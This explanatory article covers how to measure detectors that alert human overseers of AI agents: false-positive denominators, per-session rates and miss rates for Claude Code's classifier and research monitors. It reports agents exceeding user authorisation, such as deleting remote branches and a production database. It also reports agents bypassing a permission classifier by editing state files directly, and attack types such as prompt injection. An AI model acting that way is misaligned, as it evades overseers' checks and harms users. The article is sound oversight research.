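# How often alerts for human overseers of AI are right: detection rates, false-positive rates and their denominators

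## What does a detector for human overseers do, and what has to be counted?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for action against a risk. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. But an overseer can seldom look at everything. An AI agent that writes and runs code may take hundreds of actions in a day, nearly all of them harmless. So the overseer comes to rely on a detector, which is software that examines each case and raises an alert when the case seems to need a person's attention.

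To judge such a detector, we need to know how likely it is to send an alert when a situation is critical, meaning that the overseer ought to hear about it, and how likely it is to send one when the situation is not critical. Both probabilities are expressed as fractions. Most of the confusion in this field comes from the denominator of the second, because people divide the same false alerts by quite different totals and give the results the same name.

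### Why the overseer needs alerts

Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that people may catch few dangerous actions when they have to approve each one. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates are weak evidence of inattention, since most commands deserve approval. The second article also describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what looked like a coding study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands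 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a throwaway environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have clicked more freely than a developer would at work. Anthropic also has a product to promote. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no matching figure for the harmless commands in those sessions.

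Still, the direction of the result fits older research. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer must have "epistemic access", meaning they must know that a risk is imminent and what would avert it. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Designers of cockpits and power-plant control rooms faced this problem decades ago. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, called the operator's job there an "alerted-monitor role". The automation monitors the process and raises the alert, and the operator examines the data, confirms or rejects the alert, and acts.

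### Monitoring as signal detection

Researchers on human oversight take their main tool, signal detection theory, from psychology. The theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, describes any person or system that must answer yes or no based on noisy evidence. It assumes that evidence varies in strength. Cases with something to find produce stronger evidence on average than cases without, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold the observer chooses will misclassify some cases.

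Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to oversight because it separates two reasons an overseer might fail. An overseer with poor sensitivity cannot tell a bad output from a good one. An overseer with response bias sees some evidence of an error but needs more before reporting it. Better information might improve sensitivity, while different instructions might correct response bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same model to overseers that are themselves language models, so the theory is not limited to human overseers.

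An example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the separation concrete. Two people study 25 faces and then look at those 25 mixed with 25 new ones, and say of each whether they have seen it before. The first person says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The second says yes to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. If we average each person's success on old and new faces, the first scores 84% and the second 74%, and it looks as though the first has the better memory. The theory gives a different verdict. Its measure of sensitivity is

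d′ = z(share of old faces called old) − z(share of new faces called old),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For both people d′ comes to about 2. Their memories separate old faces from new equally well, if the theory's assumptions hold, and the second person is simply readier to say yes.

For a software detector, the same two quantities are the quality of its score and its threshold, which is the score at which it raises an alert.

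### Three choices that come before any rate

Computing a detection rate or a false-positive rate requires first defining which actions are critical. Anthropic's classifier uses more than twenty default rules about actions to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or disabling logs, along with exceptions and a test of whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the remote server, Anthropic counts that as dangerous, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. A more permissive company could count the deletion as harmless, in which case not flagging it would be correct rather than a miss. Much of the difficulty lies in these borderline cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger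 but then treated something the user had said as consent to it.

In air traffic control, the share of alerts counted as correct can depend on how a "critical" situation is defined. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes controllers who watch the traffic while software monitors it independently and alerts them when a situation meets "defined criteria". The controllers and the software do not always agree. In an earlier study by the same team, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers did not respond to most of the alerts. If "critical" means that the situation met the software's criteria, those alerts may all have been correct. If it means that the controller had to act because of the alert, many were not, though some controllers may already have acted or been waiting for more information. Examining the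 alerts more closely cannot settle which figure is right. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about unfair outputs, which people can detect only after choosing a standard of fairness.

Counts also depend on the unit of decision, which is whatever the tester judges and counts once, such as an action, a session, a transcript, a face or an hour. Even an action has to be defined. When an agent joins several commands into a chain, Anthropic's classifier treats the whole chain as one action. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, counts sessions instead and reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Figures in different units are not comparable. A detector that raises a false alert on 1% of harmless actions would raise at least one in about 63% of harmless sessions, if each session held 100 actions and the errors were independent.

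The threshold comes last, and it trades misses against false alerts. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A quick filter, under instruction to err toward blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Whatever the filter flags goes on to a slower stage that reasons before it answers. With both stages running, the false blocks fell to 0.4% and the misses rose to 17%. This looks like a stricter threshold, and partly it is, but on the simplest version of the theory d′ also rises, from about 2.9 to about 3.6. The reasoning seems to improve the judgment itself as well as moving the line. (With only 52 dangerous actions, both values of d′ are rough.)

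Sorkin and Woods modelled a detector and its human operator as a single detection system. They found that the usual practice, setting the detector's alert threshold to maximize its own performance, does not give the best performance of the pair. The best threshold depends on the operator's workload and on how the operator responds to alerts.

### The two-by-two table

Once those choices are made, every case falls into one of four cells. In an invented example, an agent performs 100,000 actions over ten days, and 100 of them are critical. The detector alerts on 90% of the critical actions and 1% of the others. These rates are fairly close to those Anthropic measured for its full classifier, which caught 83% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic.

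| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 90 real alerts | 10 misses | 100 |
| Not critical | 999 false alerts | 98,901 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Two of the usual measures come from the top row. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of critical cases with an alert, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of critical cases without an alert, which is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The two always add up to 100%, so each can be calculated from the other.

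The false-positive rate uses only the row below. It is the number of non-critical cases with an alert divided by all non-critical cases, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.

The predictive value, which machine-learning researchers usually call precision, is the number of correct alerts divided by all alerts, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8.3%. An overseer who opens an alert will find a critical situation about one time in twelve. The predictive value is this low despite a 1% false-positive rate because prevalence, the number of critical cases divided by all cases, is only 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.

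We can rebuild the whole table from the number of cases, the prevalence, the detection rate and the false-positive rate, but only if we have all four.

Moving the threshold changes both rows. Suppose the detector's scores for the two kinds of action follow normal curves of equal spread, as in the simplest version of the theory. Its d′ is then about 3.6. Lowering the threshold until the detector catches 95 of the 100 critical actions increases the false alerts from 999 to roughly 2,500. Raising it until the detector catches only 80 reduces them to about 280. The detector tells the two kinds of action apart equally well at all three thresholds.

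### Why accuracy cannot serve

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is the usual way to summarize the table in one number, but it can rank a detector that never alerts above one that catches nine in ten critical actions. The detector in the example gets 90 + 98,901 = 98,991 of 100,000 cases right, so its accuracy is 98.99%. A detector that never alerts would get all 99,900 non-critical actions right and all 100 critical ones wrong, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

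A detector is more accurate than one that never alerts only if more than half of its alerts are real, because each real alert adds one correct case and each false alert removes one. Our detector adds 90 and removes 999. To break even while still catching 90 critical actions, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Accuracy counts every error equally, so a false alert that wastes a minute of the overseer's time weighs as much as a missed deletion of a production database.

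Very different detectors can also have the same accuracy. A detector that misses all 100 critical actions and raises 909 false alerts makes 1,009 errors, as many as the detector in the table, so its accuracy is also 98.99%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly warns that when people make decisions with AI assistance, the usual measures of performance and reliance do not show whether the system's design has changed how much evidence a person requires before acting.

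Averaging the success rates of the two rows gives the rare critical cases as much weight as the common harmless ones. Our detector then scores 94.5% (the average of 90% and 99%) and the silent one 50%, which ranks them correctly. But the same average made one person's memory for faces look better than another's when they differed only in how readily they said yes. It also gives the same score to a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate as to one with 99% and 10%. On the actions in the table, the second detector would catch nine more critical actions and raise about 9,000 more false alerts.

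## What can "false-alarm rate" mean?

The detector in the example raised 999 false alerts in ten days. Its "false-alarm rate" is 1%, 91.7%, 0.999% or 4.2 an hour, depending on the denominator.

| Divide the 999 false alerts by | Result | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 non-critical actions | 1% | If an action is not critical, how likely is an alert? |
| 1,089 alerts | 91.7% | If an alert arrives, how likely is it to be false? |
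| 100,000 actions of both kinds | 0.999% | How much of everything the agent does will produce a false alert? |
| 240 hours | 4.2 an hour | How often will a false alert interrupt someone? |

Only the 1% is the false-positive rate. It is the share of non-critical actions that trigger an alert, so it doesn't change when critical actions become rarer or more common, provided the non-critical ones stay similar. The 91.7% is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus the predictive value of 8.3%. An overseer deciding how seriously to take the next alert needs this figure, which depends heavily on the prevalence of critical actions.

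Dividing false alerts by all cases gives almost the same result as the false-positive rate here, because nearly all the actions are non-critical. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, prefers this figure for forecasting, since a planner usually knows how many cases will arrive but not how many of them will be harmless. The two figures differ more on test sets that contain many critical cases. In one intrusion-detection data set Erbacher mentions, 40% of the samples are attacks, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise false alerts on only 0.6% of all samples. A planner who applied that 0.6% to real traffic, where attacks are rare, would underestimate the number of false alerts by about two-fifths.

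The hourly figure depends on how fast the agent works and whose hours we count. If the agent worked twice as fast, the false-positive rate would stay at 1%, but the false alerts would double to more than eight an hour. The 240 hours are for an agent that works around the clock. An overseer who handled each day's alerts in an eight-hour shift would face about 12.5 false ones an hour.

Erbacher shows that a low false-alarm percentage can still mean many false alerts an hour. His example is a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, with a detector that raises a false alert on 0.37% of packets, a rate he considers typical or even optimistic for the field. That makes about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 an hour, the network needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation assumes that someone examines every flagged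 packet separately, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole network sessions.

A tester can also lower both of the small percentages without improving the detector. Rosenblatt (2013), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates*, gives an example from brain imaging, where researchers run a separate statistical test at each of several thousand points in a scan. They could lower their errors per test by including points in the air around the patient's head. Similarly, if we add to our example 100,000 trivial actions that never set off the detector, the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, but the overseer still gets the same 999 false alerts and the share of alerts that are false stays the same.

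### How researchers have mixed up the denominators

Erbacher, of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, found five formulas for "false alarm rate" in papers on intrusion detection. Several papers divide false alerts by non-critical cases, which gives 1% for the detector in our example. One divides them by all alerts (91.7%). Three others divide missed attacks by all attacks, which is the miss rate (10%). One paper averages the false-positive rate and the miss rate (5.5%), and another adds them (11%). A 2002 paper gives no definition.

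A miss is the absence of an alert, so a formula that counts misses in its numerator cannot measure false alarms. Erbacher suspects that some of these formulas began as typing errors that later researchers copied. He could not tell whether the results were also wrong, because the papers report percentages without the counts behind them.

"Detection rate" is also ambiguous. Most of the papers use it for the share of attacks that the detector catches, which would be 90% for our detector. But one uses the formula for predictive value (8.3%), another uses the share of harmless cases that the detector correctly leaves alone (99%), and a third seems to mean accuracy (98.99%).

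These differences led to misleading comparisons in a survey of the field by Mishra and colleagues. According to Erbacher, the survey compares the detection rates of three papers that each used a different formula. It also compares their "false alarm rates", although two of the papers divided false alerts by harmless cases and the third divided misses by attacks. The survey includes no warning about this. If all three papers had tested the detector in our example, the comparison would have made it look like three detectors of very different quality.

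Many of the examples in Erbacher's review came from the first five pages of a Google Scholar search limited to 2017, so they show that the confusion reached prominent papers but not how common it was. He recommends abandoning both terms, which he considers "too compromised to have any meaning".

The problem also occurs in meteorology, where two accepted terms have almost identical names. According to EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, the "false alarm rate" is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions when the event did not happen, while the "false alarm ratio" is the number of false alarms divided by the number of forecasts of the event. METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures*, part of the manual for a forecast-checking program, gives one statistic the alternative name "False Alarm Rate (not Ratio)".

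Finley's tornado forecasts from 1884 show how much the denominator matters. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, reports that he forecast a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, and that there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado. His false alarm ratio, which divides the false alarms by the number of tornado forecasts, was therefore 72%. His false alarm rate, which divides them by the number of occasions without a tornado, was 2.6%.

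In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes and colleagues reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three out of four warnings were false. The denominator was warnings, so they should have called it a false alarm ratio. In their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), they surveyed articles published in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007. Of 26 articles that used the terms, 10 (38%) used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The sample was small and came from one publisher, but the articles were peer-reviewed and the field had agreed definitions.

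In their correction, Barnes and colleagues ask authors to state how they calculate each statistic. They also suggest replacing "false alarm rate" with "probability of false detection" and "false alarm ratio" with "probability of false alarm". The new names look less alike, but "probability of false alarm" still doesn't specify what the probability is conditional on. A reader could take it to mean the chance that a warning is false, as Barnes and colleagues intend, or the chance of a warning when no tornado is coming.

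Even "false-positive rate" has more than one meaning. Rosenblatt's glossary for statisticians lists both "False Alarm Rate" and "False Positives Rate" as alternative names for the false discovery rate, the average share of positive findings that are false. Its denominator is the number of positive findings, which are the equivalent of alerts.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses the term this way. The researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints and measured how many each of twelve systems found. They also ran the systems on clean copies, with no added errors. Because a real paper can contain mistakes of its own, language models and automated checks then judged whether each flag on a clean copy pointed to a real problem. The benchmark's "false-positive rate" is the share of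 all flags on the clean copies that were judged clearly false.

The definition is explicit, but the figure is still easy to misread. On the clean copies of the 15 machine-learning papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with a one-sentence prompt, of which 12 were false. With a 978-line prompt, it raised 69 flags, of which 9 were false. The number of false flags fell by a quarter, yet the "false-positive rate" rose from about 9% to 13%, because its denominator is the total number of flags. The longer prompt had roughly halved the number of flags about general issues, which were rarely wrong.

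With the longer prompt, false flags fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per paper, and the system found more of the planted errors, 81.1% against 63.9%. On these counts, the rise from 9% to 13% doesn't reflect a growing tendency to object to sound work; the system did so less often, though a difference of three false flags could easily be chance. The rise still matters to an author who opens a single flag, because that flag is somewhat more likely to be wrong.

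It would be hard to calculate a false-positive rate for these reviewers in the sense of the 1% in our example, because we would have to count everything in the papers that a system could have flagged wrongly but did not. It is unclear whether to count sentences, equations or citations. Without a chosen unit, there is no number of non-critical cases to divide by, which may be why Zubeldia and colleagues divided by the number of flags.

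### From a rate per action to a rate per session

Even if everyone divides by non-critical cases, the false-alarm rate will usually be higher per session than per action, because the detector has many chances to err in each session.

Suppose the false-positive rate per action is f and a harmless session contains n actions. The chance that one action passes without an alert is 1 − f. If the errors are independent, meaning that an alert on one action makes an alert on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n actions pass is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The remaining sessions contain at least one alert:

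share of harmless sessions with an alert = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1% and n at 100, this gives the 63% from the earlier example. The result is about 10% for sessions of 10 actions and more than 99.9% for sessions of 1,000. To raise an alert in only 1% of harmless 100-action sessions, the detector would need a per-action false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

Statisticians have separate names for the two kinds of error. In Rosenblatt's guide, the per-comparison error rate is the average number of false findings divided by the number of tests. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a whole family of tests. Researchers choose which tests belong in a family, and Rosenblatt asks, half seriously, why they should not treat every test in science as part of one family. Testers likewise have to decide what counts as a session, since an agent that runs for a month without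 stopping might have one session or thirty.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both kinds of rate for the same detector. In the experiment, an AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it not to share. A second agent keeps asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and sometimes the first agent reveals it. The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It scores each call (a request to the model for a reply or an action) before the model writes any output. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asked for the secret.

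On test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret. It also flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout, close to the intended 5%. But those episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. With f at 5% and n at 23, the formula predicts at least one flag in 69% of them, and Raghav found at least one in 59%. Of all the calls the probe flagged, 76% were not leaks. The probe's "false-alarm rate" could therefore be 5%, 59% or 76%, depending on whether the denominator is control calls, refusing episodes or flagged calls.

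Which of these rates matters depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, as Raghav points out, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If any flag stops the agent, the operator needs the rate per episode, and this probe would stop most episodes in which the agent did nothing wrong.

The formula predicted too many flagged episodes because the false flags clustered in some episodes and left others with none. Multiplying by (1 − f) once per call is correct only if whether a call is flagged is independent of the earlier calls. The calls here aren't independent, because each one's input contains the conversation so far. Neighbouring calls therefore share much of their input, and whatever sets off the probe once may well set it off again. Differences in episode length may also explain part of the gap, since the calculation assumes every episode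 had the median 23 calls.

The share of harmless sessions with at least one false alert depends heavily on how the alerts cluster. If 1,000 harmless sessions of 100 actions each produce 1,000 false alerts, the false-positive rate per action is 1%. If each session contains exactly one of those alerts, 100% of sessions are affected. If the detector goes off at every action in 10 sessions and never in the rest, only 1% are. Independent errors at the same rate in every session would affect about 63%. If errors were independent but half the sessions had a 2% rate per action and the other half had none, about 43% would be affected. The rate per session therefore can't be calculated from the rate per action without knowing how the alerts cluster. The average number of false alerts per session is n × f, or one, in every case.

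Anyone who needs a false-alarm rate per session should measure it on whole sessions. Some recent research on monitoring AI systems defines its error rates this way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses "false alarm risk" for the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. *E-valuator* (2025) uses "false alarm rate" for much the same thing, with an agent's whole trajectory as the unit.

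The method in *E-valuator* avoids the independence assumption by recording only the highest score from each trajectory in a calibration set. A trajectory triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so we can rank these maximum scores and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. Clustering within a trajectory no longer matters because each trajectory contributes one number. To account for chance variation in the calibration set, the user chooses a limit and a probability, and the method guarantees with that probability that the false-alarm rate per trajectory stays below the limit. Such guarantees hold only if later trajectories resemble those in the calibration set.

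Raghav also tried a threshold that flagged only about 5% of refusing episodes. It was so strict that the probe caught just 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the leak. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.1% of the calls in refusing episodes. Both rates describe the same probe at the same threshold, but someone who saw only the 0.1% could think it was fifty times better than another probe with a 5% rate per episode. Even the 5% is slightly optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes themselves, only 51 of which were refusals. A threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes.

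## How is the detection rate estimated when critical situations are rare?

In Raghav's experiment, a flag raised after the leak would have been no use to anyone hoping to keep the secret. So the detection rate an overseer needs is the probability of an alert, early enough to act on, given that the case is critical:

detection rate = critical cases with an alert in time ÷ all critical cases.

The detection rate is hard to estimate when critical cases are rare, because testers have to find or create enough of them and also identify the ones that raised no alert.

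### Counting only the alerts that come in time

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much timing changes the result. They built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. Some harmful transcripts contain a decomposition attack, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. Others contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

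Each harmful transcript has a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

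These are the results on decomposition attacks for four monitors, all using the same language model. Each figure is the monitor's best result while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor does | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
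| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts quotes from the conversation, then scores the quotes | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that flags the most harmful transcripts is the worst of the four at flagging them inside the window. It loses credit almost entirely for flagging before the window opens, which is less serious for an overseer than flagging late. Someone who hears about the phishing email at message 14 can still stop the attack. Pramod and colleagues count early flags as errors because they interrupt an agent that has not yet committed to any harm. Of the 21 early flags they inspected, many pointed to preparatory steps, and only one came when the conversation so far contained nothing harmful.

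So if "in time" means before the harm is done, the true figures are probably closer to the left-hand column. They are somewhat lower because that column also counts false alerts that happened to be raised in conversations that later turned harmful. Where the window starts is also partly a matter of judgment. Language models chose the starting message, and when two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

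The figures in the right-hand column are also somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the scores for decomposition attacks fell by about 12 points on average.

The window is shorter for prompt injections, with a median of two messages rather than ten. The monitor that judges the agent's current action flagged 99.7% of these attacks at some point and 94.9% inside the window. But a person can hardly read an alert and step in within two messages when the agent is running at full speed, so an alert inside the window helps only if the agent also pauses. Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem by checking each action before it runs.

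### Where the critical cases come from

Logged incidents are the most realistic source, since an agent did these things during real work. But an incident enters the log only if somebody notices it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe data on agent failures as scarce and skewed. Public databases record harms only once they become public, so they contain dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a live production database, but not the subtler failures that companies find internally and keep quiet about. If the incidents that people notice are also easier for software to notice, a detection rate measured on them will be too high. The measured rate can also be too low where a detector already blocks dangerous actions, because the log of harms then consists mostly of the ones it missed.

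A seeded test places a known critical case in the live stream. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human overseers this way, with synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses. If the testers constructed the case, they know the right answer. If they took it from past activity, they should first settle the answer with plenty of time and resources, then see what the overseers catch under a normal workload. The same method works for software. Its weakness is that the testers decide how obvious the cases are. In Anthropic's study of human testers, the seeded commands were all clearly dangerous, and the classifier blocked 89% of them, compared with 83% of the real dangerous actions in its earlier evaluation. The difference could easily be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if the seeded commands were more obvious.

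Researchers can generate synthetic cases by the thousand, but these may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Pramod and colleagues used a single language model to write every agent message and tool output they added to their transcripts. They expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, because a real attacker can try something new. Results on attacks designed to beat a particular detector tend to understate safety instead. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. The 7% also includes attacks that Apollo had shared with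 Anthropic beforehand. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's evaluation of the Claude Code classifier used both logged and synthetic critical cases and reported the results for each separately. The table gives the error rates for the quick filter alone and with the reasoning stage added.

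| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The data thefts were synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, to send out sensitive data, for example by posting it to a website, pushing code to an untrusted server or hiding a password in a web address.

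Anthropic calls the 52 real actions "overeager", meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The set is small because it includes an action only if an agent attempted something dangerous in real work and somebody then captured and labelled it. It therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

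The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the most informative of the miss rates, but it may be too low. Anthropic adjusted the quick filter to miss fewer of these same 52 actions and also used them to compare designs, finding for instance that the classifier did worse when it could read the agent's own messages. A classifier adjusted on a set of cases usually does better on that set than on new ones.

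The filter's 6.6% miss rate in the table doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the figure. It could be an average over several runs, in which case the 17% may be an average too. The calculations below treat the 17% as 9 misses out of 52 (17.3%).

### What a second stage costs

When a case raises an alert only if two stages both flag it, the rates multiply:

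detection rate of both stages = d₁ × d₂

false-positive rate of both stages = f₁ × f₂

Here d₁ is the share of critical cases that the filter flags, and d₂ is the share of those flagged cases that the reasoning stage flags too. The f's are the same shares for non-critical cases.

Anthropic's filter flagged 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, and the two stages together flagged 83%. The reasoning stage kept 83 ÷ 93.4, or about 89%, of the correct alerts that reached it, and 0.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 5%, of the false ones. On the synthetic thefts, it kept about 96% of the correct alerts. A stage that can only cancel alerts lowers the detection rate unless it keeps every correct one.

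Adding the reasoning stage can still be worthwhile. At these rates, the filter alone would produce about 93 real alerts and 8,490 false ones from the 100,000 actions in our example. Both stages together would produce 83 real alerts and 400 false ones. The reasoning stage would therefore miss about ten critical actions that the filter had flagged, but it would remove about 8,100 false alerts.

The multiplication is exact only if d₂ and f₂ are the rates for cases that the filter has already flagged. People sometimes test two detectors separately and multiply the results, which assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose two detectors each have a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and an alert requires both to flag the case. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 81% of critical cases and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. If they make all their errors on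 the same cases, the pair catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, the same as either detector alone.

Anthropic's filter and reasoning stage are likely to make many of the same errors, because their inputs differ only in the final instruction. The safe course is to run the two stages together and measure the result, as Anthropic did.

### How much 52 cases can show

Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a classifier that catches 92% of such cases and with one that catches 70%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. If the true miss rate were 8.2%, nine or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30.3%, nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

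Estimating a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points would take about 220 cases. The classifier missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic thefts, which gives an interval of roughly 4% to 7%. This does not overlap with the interval for the real actions, so the classifier is almost certainly better at recognising these thefts than at recognising overeager behaviour. The narrower interval for thefts does not make the estimate for overeager behaviour more precise.

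These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that each case is an independent draw from the critical cases the detector will be used on, and they cannot correct for incidents that nobody noticed.

A related calculation gives the number of cases needed to support a claim such as "this detector catches at least 95%". If the true detection rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all of n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A tester who sees no misses in 59 cases can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 95%. Claiming at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 cases without a miss. If the detector misses even one case, the tester needs many more cases to support the same claim.

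| Detection rate to support | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 dangerous actions, the result would have supported a detection rate of about 94% and no higher.

The rarer critical actions are, the longer testers have to wait to observe enough of them. The agent in our example performs 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are critical, so it produces 299 critical actions in about a month. If only one action in 100,000 were critical, the same number would take more than eight years. This delay is the practical reason for using seeded and synthetic tests. But 299 variations on the same forbidden command are not 299 independent cases, because a detector that recognises one will probably recognise them all.

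### Cases the detector never sees

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, never reach Claude Code's classifier. Neither do actions that the user's own rules allow, or edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic lets these edits through to keep routine coding fast and because developers can review them later in version control, which records changes to the code.

To test detection, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The prompts ask for routine operations work in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk is not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project, which the classifier did not examine.

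The miss rate was 81.0% across all the actions and 70.3% across the 160 the classifier examined.

| | Critical actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Did not reach it | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The rule that decides which actions go to the classifier acts as another stage before it. The rule passed on 91 of the 142 critical actions (64%), and the classifier caught 27 of those 91 (30%). The system as a whole therefore caught 19% of the critical actions, the product of the two rates.

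The 70% figure is the one needed to improve the classifier, but someone who relies on the product for protection needs the 81% figure, because an unauthorised change does the same damage whether or not the classifier had a chance to stop it. The difference matters in practice because agents readily switch from one route to the other. When the command-line tool they expected was unavailable, they edited the underlying state files directly. The miss rate was 92.9% on artifact cleanup, the family of tasks where this happened most.

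Whether an edit inside the project is critical depends on the definition. Ji and colleagues judged actions by whether the user had authorised them, so by their definition an unauthorised edit that has the same effect as a forbidden command is just as critical. Anthropic could reply that edits inside the project are usually reversible and therefore not critical. It does not say whether any of its 52 dangerous actions were edits of this kind. If none were, the 17% applies only to the classifier, not the whole system.

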